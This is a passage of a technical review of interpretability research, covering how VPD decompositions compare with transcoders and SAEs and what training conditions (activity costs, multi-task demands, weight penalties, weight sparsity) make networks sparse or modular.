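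The table shows how well the model predicts text with different components in use. The last column gives the share of the original training after which the model had the same loss.

| Components in use | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded components at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with *g* above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
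| Only those with *g* above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Keeping only the needed components raises the loss by 0.23, which sets the model back to an early stage of training. This resembles the 10% that Gao and colleagues reported for GPT-4 with an SAE, but they replaced the activations of only one layer in a much larger model.

Bushnaq and colleagues also compared VPD with transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to imitate a model's MLP layers. They replaced all four MLP layers at once and measured the rise in loss. VPD raised the loss less than transcoders with the same number of active parts, under three ways of counting them. However, they had trained VPD to preserve the model's final output and the transcoders to reproduce each layer's activations. When they trained both on the same objective, VPD no longer had a general advantage, although it held up better than the transcoders when they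 tested it on an objective other than the one used in training.

The components were about as easy to interpret as the transcoders' latents. To test this, a language model was given several passages on which a component was needed and one on which it was not, and had to pick out the exception. VPD matched the ordinary transcoders only when the researchers ignored values of *g* below 0.1. The case for VPD therefore depends more on its components' link to the weights than on how easy they are to interpret.

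### Six components or 150

The search for harmful combinations also reveals a weakness in learned masks. On the prompt "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues kept their components fixed and looked for a small set that would produce this prediction when they deleted the rest. Six were enough, and they seemed easy to interpret. One group carried the information that a princess is female, and another responded to the verb and favoured a pronoun.

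With only these six, the probability rose to 0.895, so the full model must contain other components that lower it, which the mask had removed. When the researchers searched for harmful strengths for the supposedly unneeded components instead of removing them, the probability fell below 0.0005. They then repeated the selection with such harmful combinations included and got a set of 150 components. With this set, the probability under the same kind of attack was 0.443.

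Six components are enough to produce the word, but they don't explain well how the model produces it. Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem affects much work that uses masks to find subnetworks. Csordás and colleagues partly guard against it by also deleting the weights a mask kept and testing what remains. This test shows that the function depended on those weights, but not that the mask found all the weights involved.

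### Does the method create the sparsity it finds?

VPD assumes that a network does not use all of its mechanisms on every input, and two of its penalties push down the number of components needed. The count of 205 components per token therefore depends partly on the strength of those penalties, just as an SAE's L0 depends on its settings. Decomposing a model with random weights would be a useful control, as it was for SAEs.

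The strongest reply is that the number of components in use hardly changed when Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with between half and four times as many available. In each run, about 6,500 to 7,000 components were needed at least once per million tokens, and sparsity and accuracy were roughly the same. (The figure of 10,000 above comes from a different threshold.) In the transcoders, the number of latents in use grew almost in proportion to the dictionary. The size of the dictionary therefore does not determine what VPD finds, although the penalties still might.

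A second reply comes from the toy networks, where the stochastic method returned dense components when the network needed them. But when Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey set the penalty too high, the dense block in the output weights split into about 100 parts. The values of *g* also fell well below 1 and the reconstruction got worse, but these warning signs would be harder to notice in a language model, where the reconstruction is never perfect and nobody knows the right answer. In toy networks whose functions span several layers, the results also varied with the random starting weights.

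Another difficulty is that components VPD labels "unneeded" can still matter in combination. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for harmful combinations of these components and measured how far the language model's predictions moved from the original. The difference was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160, compared with 67 when all the weights are set to zero.

Bushnaq and colleagues reply that requiring complete robustness would be too strict, because each unused component adds a little random interference and a thorough search can find ablations whose small effects add up. They suggest requiring robustness only to the ablations that someone is likely to perform. That is sensible for a person editing a model, but it leaves no natural threshold for calling a component "needed", just as there is none for calling a neuron "active".

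Scale is another limit. The smallest model in which Han and colleagues compared 46 tasks is over 350 times as large as the one decomposed with VPD. VPD also finds rank-one components within single matrices, so a mechanism that spans several layers appears as several components. Bushnaq and colleagues have a method for grouping these components, but they did not tune it carefully, and it misses groups whose members act on different tokens.

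In an early test of how useful the components are for editing a model, Bushnaq and colleagues took one that the model needs to complete emoticons and changed the component's output so that the model would continue with the letter "o". They compared this with ordinary fine-tuning of a small addition to the same matrix. Fine-tuning on ten examples disturbed nearby text less than the manual edit did, but text elsewhere more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. The researchers had also picked this case because the model seemed to have a few components devoted to emoticons.

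## What makes a network sparse or modular?

To find out why training makes a network sparse or modular, researchers train many small networks and change one condition at a time, such as the penalty on activity, the penalty on weights or the mix of tasks. Analyzing a trained network can reveal its structure, but not why training produced it.

### Activity costs and the range of the variables

Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, asked when it is most efficient for each neuron to respond to only one variable. Their model network encodes several variables as weighted sums in neurons whose activity cannot be negative, and it must recover the variables exactly. They looked for the code that minimizes the average squared activity plus a penalty on squared weights.

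If a neuron responds to a variable that can fall below zero, it needs a constant offset to keep its activity from going negative, and this offset adds to the penalty. Suppose two variables, *x* and *y*, each range from −1 to 1. A modular code has one neuron for *x* + 1 and another for *y* + 1. A mixed code rotates the two responses by 45 degrees, so one neuron responds to 0.71(*x* + *y*) and the other to 0.71(*x* − *y*), each with the smallest offset that prevents negative activity. The rotation leaves the total squared weight unchanged, so only the activity differs.

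| Equally common inputs (*x*, *y*) | Offset per neuron, modular | Offset per neuron, mixed | Activity cost, modular | Activity cost, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | 1 | 1.41 | 4 | 6 |
| (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | 1 | 0.71 | 3 | 2 |

In the first row, both variables can be at their lowest at once, so a neuron that adds them needs a large offset. In the second row this never happens, so a neuron can mix them with a smaller offset.

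The general condition applies after shifting each variable to have a mean of 0 and, if necessary, flipping its sign so that its lowest value is no further from 0 than its highest. The best code is then modular if every set of weights *w* that combines at least two variables satisfies

$$\Big(\min_t \sum_j w_j s_j(t)\Big)^2 + \sum_{j \neq k} w_j w_k \langle s_j s_k \rangle \;>\; \sum_j \Big(w_j \min_t s_j(t)\Big)^2$$

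Here *sⱼ(t)* is the value of variable *j* on input *t*, and the angle brackets mean an average over inputs. The first term is the squared offset of a mixed neuron, and the right-hand side is the sum of the squared offsets of separate neurons. The middle term accounts for correlations. If any set of weights violates the inequality, at least part of the best code is mixed.

The condition always holds if every pair of variables reaches all four combinations of its extreme values. The variables don't have to be independent. If (1, 1) and (−1, −1) each made up 40% of the inputs in the first row and the other two combinations each made up 10%, *x* and *y* would have a correlation of 0.6, but the costs would still be 4 and 6. A few extreme inputs can therefore determine whether the best code is modular. In one of their datasets, removing a single point changed it from modular to mixed.

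Dorrell and colleagues proved this only for linear codes, but they found similar behaviour in nonlinear networks. In one experiment, a network received an image with one bright pixel and had to output which of nine regions contained the pixel and its position within that region. With ReLU neurons and penalties on activity and weights, the hidden layer used separate neurons for region and position, but without these constraints it did not. Removing the extreme combinations of region and position from the training data made the neurons mix the two much more, while removing the combinations along the diagonal did not.

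The role of the offset is consistent with the finding that softplus networks, whose activity is always positive, separate their modules into different units more than tanh networks do. It also suggests another reason for mixed selectivity in the brain. If two variables never reach their extremes together in an experiment, encoding both in the same neurons saves energy even if the animal gains nothing from the extra dimensions.

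### Tasks that depend on context

A network can also have modules for contexts instead of variables. The right choice often depends on context. A shopper, for example, might choose a ripe banana to eat now and a less ripe one for tomorrow. In *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2024) trained networks with one hidden layer on problems like this. Each stimulus had several yes-or-no features, and the network had to classify it by a rule that depended on the context. The number of such tasks ranged from one to 20.

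They also varied the form of the input, from a low-dimensional one in which each feature had its own direction to a high-dimensional one in which each input dimension responded to one particular combination of features.

| Input | Few tasks | Many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Low-dimensional | Separate units for each context | Separate units for each context |
| High-dimensional | No modules | Separate subspaces on shared units |

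With low-dimensional input, a linear readout usually cannot apply a different rule in each context, so the hidden layer must transform the input first. If a different group of units is active in each context, the readout can learn a separate rule from each group. Splitting the stimuli by some other feature may also work for one task, but such a split is less likely to work for every task as the number of tasks grows. With high-dimensional input, a linear readout could already solve every task, so the network doesn't need to split the stimuli. Johnston and Fusi attribute the subspaces that still appear with many tasks to regularities in the required answers.

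A network can have separate units for different contexts and still share most of its units. To map where separate units emerge, one analysis counted a network as having them if more than 5% of its hidden units were active in only one context. In *When and why modular representations emerge*, Johnston and Fusi (2026) state that, for complex behaviour in general, modules emerge within a region only when its input is low-dimensional. These modules do not require anatomical constraints.

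Learning many tasks can also make activity sparse without making the units modular. In *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning*, Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) trained recurrent ReLU networks to take a series of noisy observations of a point in a plane and report which side of each of several lines it was on. After training, only about 10% of the 64 neurons were active at any time, although the training objective didn't reward sparse activity.

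These neurons still had mixed selectivity, because they responded to both of the point's coordinates. The two coordinates had separate directions, which were nearly perpendicular when the task involved many lines. The code was therefore sparse but not modular at the level of individual neurons, although the coordinates were separable along other directions.

Vafidis and colleagues found that GPT-2-style transformers trained on the same tasks were not sparse, unlike the recurrent networks. This difference may be due more to which dimensions they measured than to what each architecture learns. They measured neurons in the recurrent networks but coordinates of the final embedding in the transformers, where no ReLU sets values to exactly zero.

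### Tasks that interfere with one another

Sharing representations between tasks helps a network learn, but it can prevent the network from doing two tasks at once. *Geometry of Shared Representations* (Henselman-Petrusek, Segert and colleagues, 2019) summarises work on this trade-off by Musslick and others. The paper's example has four tasks, in which a person sees a coloured word and responds to either the colour or the word, by either speaking or pointing.

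Suppose a network has four groups of units, one each for colour, word, speech and pointing. Naming the colour activates the groups in the pattern (1, 0, 1, 0), and pointing in response to the word gives (0, 1, 0, 1). Doing both at once gives (1, 1, 1, 1), but so does reading the word aloud while pointing in response to the colour, so the pattern does not specify which response belongs to which stimulus. If the network has separate colour and word units for speaking and for pointing, the two combinations produce different patterns.

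Musslick and colleagues found that networks trained on one task at a time tended to share units between tasks. These networks learned quickly because every trial with a colour helped with both colour tasks. Networks trained to do several tasks at once learned more slowly but developed separate representations. Henselman-Petrusek and colleagues confirmed the difference by measuring the geometry of the hidden layer, which a classifier could use to identify how a network had been trained more than 95% of the time. When they alternated between the two kinds of training, their measure of sharing had a correlation of 0.96 with the networks' error on simultaneous tasks. This is good evidence that the demands of training cause the separation, because the changes occurred within the same networks.

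The networks that Vafidis and colleagues trained also did all their tasks at once, but they did not use separate units for each task. All the tasks were questions about the same point, so the networks could use one estimate of that point for every task without conflict.

Interference can also arise when a network learns tasks one after another. In *When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning?*, Korte, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary recurrent network with one that had a built-in module for each of two tasks. In each task, the networks learned where six plants belonged on a dial in summer and in winter, with a fixed angle between each plant's two positions. The angle in the second task was the same as in the first, slightly different or very different. The researchers varied the size of the starting weights, because networks that start with small weights tend to learn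 lower-dimensional representations.

Activity was high-dimensional when the starting weights were large and low-dimensional when they were small. The built-in modules affected the geometry of activity mainly when the starting weights were small. The modular network's subspaces were closely aligned when the tasks were the same and further apart the more the tasks differed. This pattern was weaker in the ordinary network, which also had more interference when its starting weights were small.

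Korte and colleagues caution that the size of the starting weights affects other aspects of training besides dimensionality. Close alignment by their measure is surprising, because activity in two separate modules would normally lie at right angles whatever the tasks were. The angles may not compare the two tasks directly, since the paper describes splitting the stimuli by an associated "feature", a word it also uses for the season.

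### A penalty on weights

Penalizing connections may also make networks modular. *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks* (Shi, Ouyang and Qian, 2026) cites earlier evolutionary simulations in which networks became more modular when selection penalized connections, and tests whether a penalty on weights has a similar effect in ordinary training.

The network had three hidden layers of 300 ReLU units. It received two seven-bit binary numbers, *a* and *b*, and applied five rules to them at once: *a* + *b*, *ab*, *a*², *b*² and *a*(*a* + *b*). Each rule had its own output units, but all five shared the hidden layers. An L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights, while an L2 penalty adds up their squares.

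The researchers estimated how much each rule's output would change if they removed a given weight. In each weight matrix, they listed the most important quarter of the weights for each rule, leaving out any with practically no effect. If *pᵣ* is the share of a weight's importance that belongs to rule *r*, counting only the rules that list it, the weight's score is

$$z = \frac{\sum_r p_r^2 - \tfrac{1}{5}}{1 - \tfrac{1}{5}}$$

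A weight gets a score of 0 if it is equally important to all five rules, 0.375 if it is equally important to only two, and 1 if it matters to only one. The modularity score *M* is the average of these scores, with more important weights counting for more. *M* measures how the importance of weights is spread across rules, not how active the units are, so every unit could be active on every input even if *M* were 1.

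Without a penalty, the median *M* across 30 networks was 0.277 in the deepest of the three hidden-layer weight matrices. An L1 penalty raised it to 0.481 at strength 1 and 0.883 at strength 5. The effect had levelled off by strength 10, where the median was 0.874. The middle matrix became less specialised than the deepest one, and the first continued to serve several rules. Shi, Ouyang and Qian suggest that early layers compute intermediate results that several rules can use.

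An L2 penalty of strength 5 worked less well, with a lower *M* in the deeper matrices and more weights needed for each rule. An L1 penalty pushes equally hard on large and small weights, so it can drive unneeded ones to zero. An L2 penalty pushes less as a weight shrinks, so many small weights remain.

Some of the rise in *M* may come from shorter lists of important weights, since a strong penalty leaves fewer weights that have any effect. If each rule picked equally important weights at random, *M* would be about 0.51 when each picked a quarter of the weights and about 0.98 when each picked 1%. The unpenalised network's score of 0.277 therefore means that its rules share important weights more than they would by chance. Interpreting the penalised network's score of 0.883 would require the chance level for lists as short as the ones in that network.

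The researchers also deleted every weight except those on one rule's list. With an L1 penalty of strength 5, the remaining network performed that rule almost as well as the full network, which shows that a small part of the network is enough for one rule. It did worse on the other rules, but this was bound to happen because the researchers had also deleted the weights leading to those rules' output units. Deleting only weights in the hidden layers would be a better test of whether the rules are separate there.

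Another test combined the parts for addition and multiplication to compute *a*(*a* + *b*) without further training, by feeding *a* and the result of the addition into the part for multiplication. With penalties of strength 5 and 10, this worked at least as well as the full network did on that rule. It also worked without a penalty, though with much larger parts, so reusing a function does not require sparse weights.

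The penalty's effect on activations was less consistent. Strengthening it concentrated the variance of the activity in fewer directions but did not steadily reduce correlations between units. Neither measure shows how many units are active on an input.

### Transformers with very few weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) forced language models to be sparse. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

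They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, with everything outside the circuit fixed at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well. The circuit for quotation marks had only nine connections. One neuron detected an opening quotation mark, another recorded whether it was single or double, and an attention head carried that information to the end of the string.

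A circuit alone was enough for the model to perform its task, and it was also necessary, because deleting it severely harmed performance. But these circuits come from learned masks, so they may be incomplete, like the six components for "The princess lost her crown".

For a model of fixed size, removing more weights made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also describe the models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

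Their activations were also sparse, partly because the researchers allowed only one value in four to be nonzero in the neurons and attention channels, and wherever a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. They did not restrict the residual stream itself, yet it became sparser as they removed more weights. Its values are rarely exactly zero, so they measured its sparsity by kurtosis, which is high when most values are close to the average and a few are far from it. A few outlier coordinates can also raise kurtosis, so kurtosis is weaker evidence of sparsity than a count of inactive dimensions would be.

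In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether people can describe what single weights in these models do. They removed one weight at a time, and a language model wrote rules for when the removal mattered, such as "after an opening quotation mark". The best rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it only where the rule didn't apply undid at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text and keep working on new text.

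By this test, 15.0% of the nonzero weights in the OpenAI model had a reliable description, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model. A fairer comparison is between two models that Drori (2026) trained with the same architecture on the same simple stories, where the figures were 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the dense one. Sparse training made a larger share of the nonzero weights describable, but about 90% of those in Drori's sparse model still failed the test. That model also has a dense output layer, which Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say recovers some of the capability that fully sparse training loses.

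### Ordinary training

Most language models are trained under few of these pressures. Training commonly includes weight decay, which shrinks weights much as an L2 penalty does, but usually no L1 penalty and no penalty on activity. Many models also have SwiGLU neurons, whose activations can be negative, so the argument about offsets does not directly apply to them. A modular network trained under a strong penalty shows that a modular solution exists and that training can reach it, but not that a model trained without the penalty has the same solution in a hidden form.

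The networks trained without a penalty in these experiments were less modular, and they are better evidence about ordinary training than the penalised ones. But ordinary training can produce structure without explicitly rewarding it. The neurons of T5-Base were rarely active even though its training did not penalise activity, and large language models use partly different neurons for language and reasoning.

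Gao, Rajaram and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model together with small networks that translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model, but they call the results preliminary. One circuit in a sparse model tracks how deeply lists are nested in code by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so the signal should weaken in long lists. As expected, the sparse model often failed to close long nested lists correctly, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. The dense models may therefore use a similar average, but the shared mistake does not show that they compute it with an equally small set of parts.
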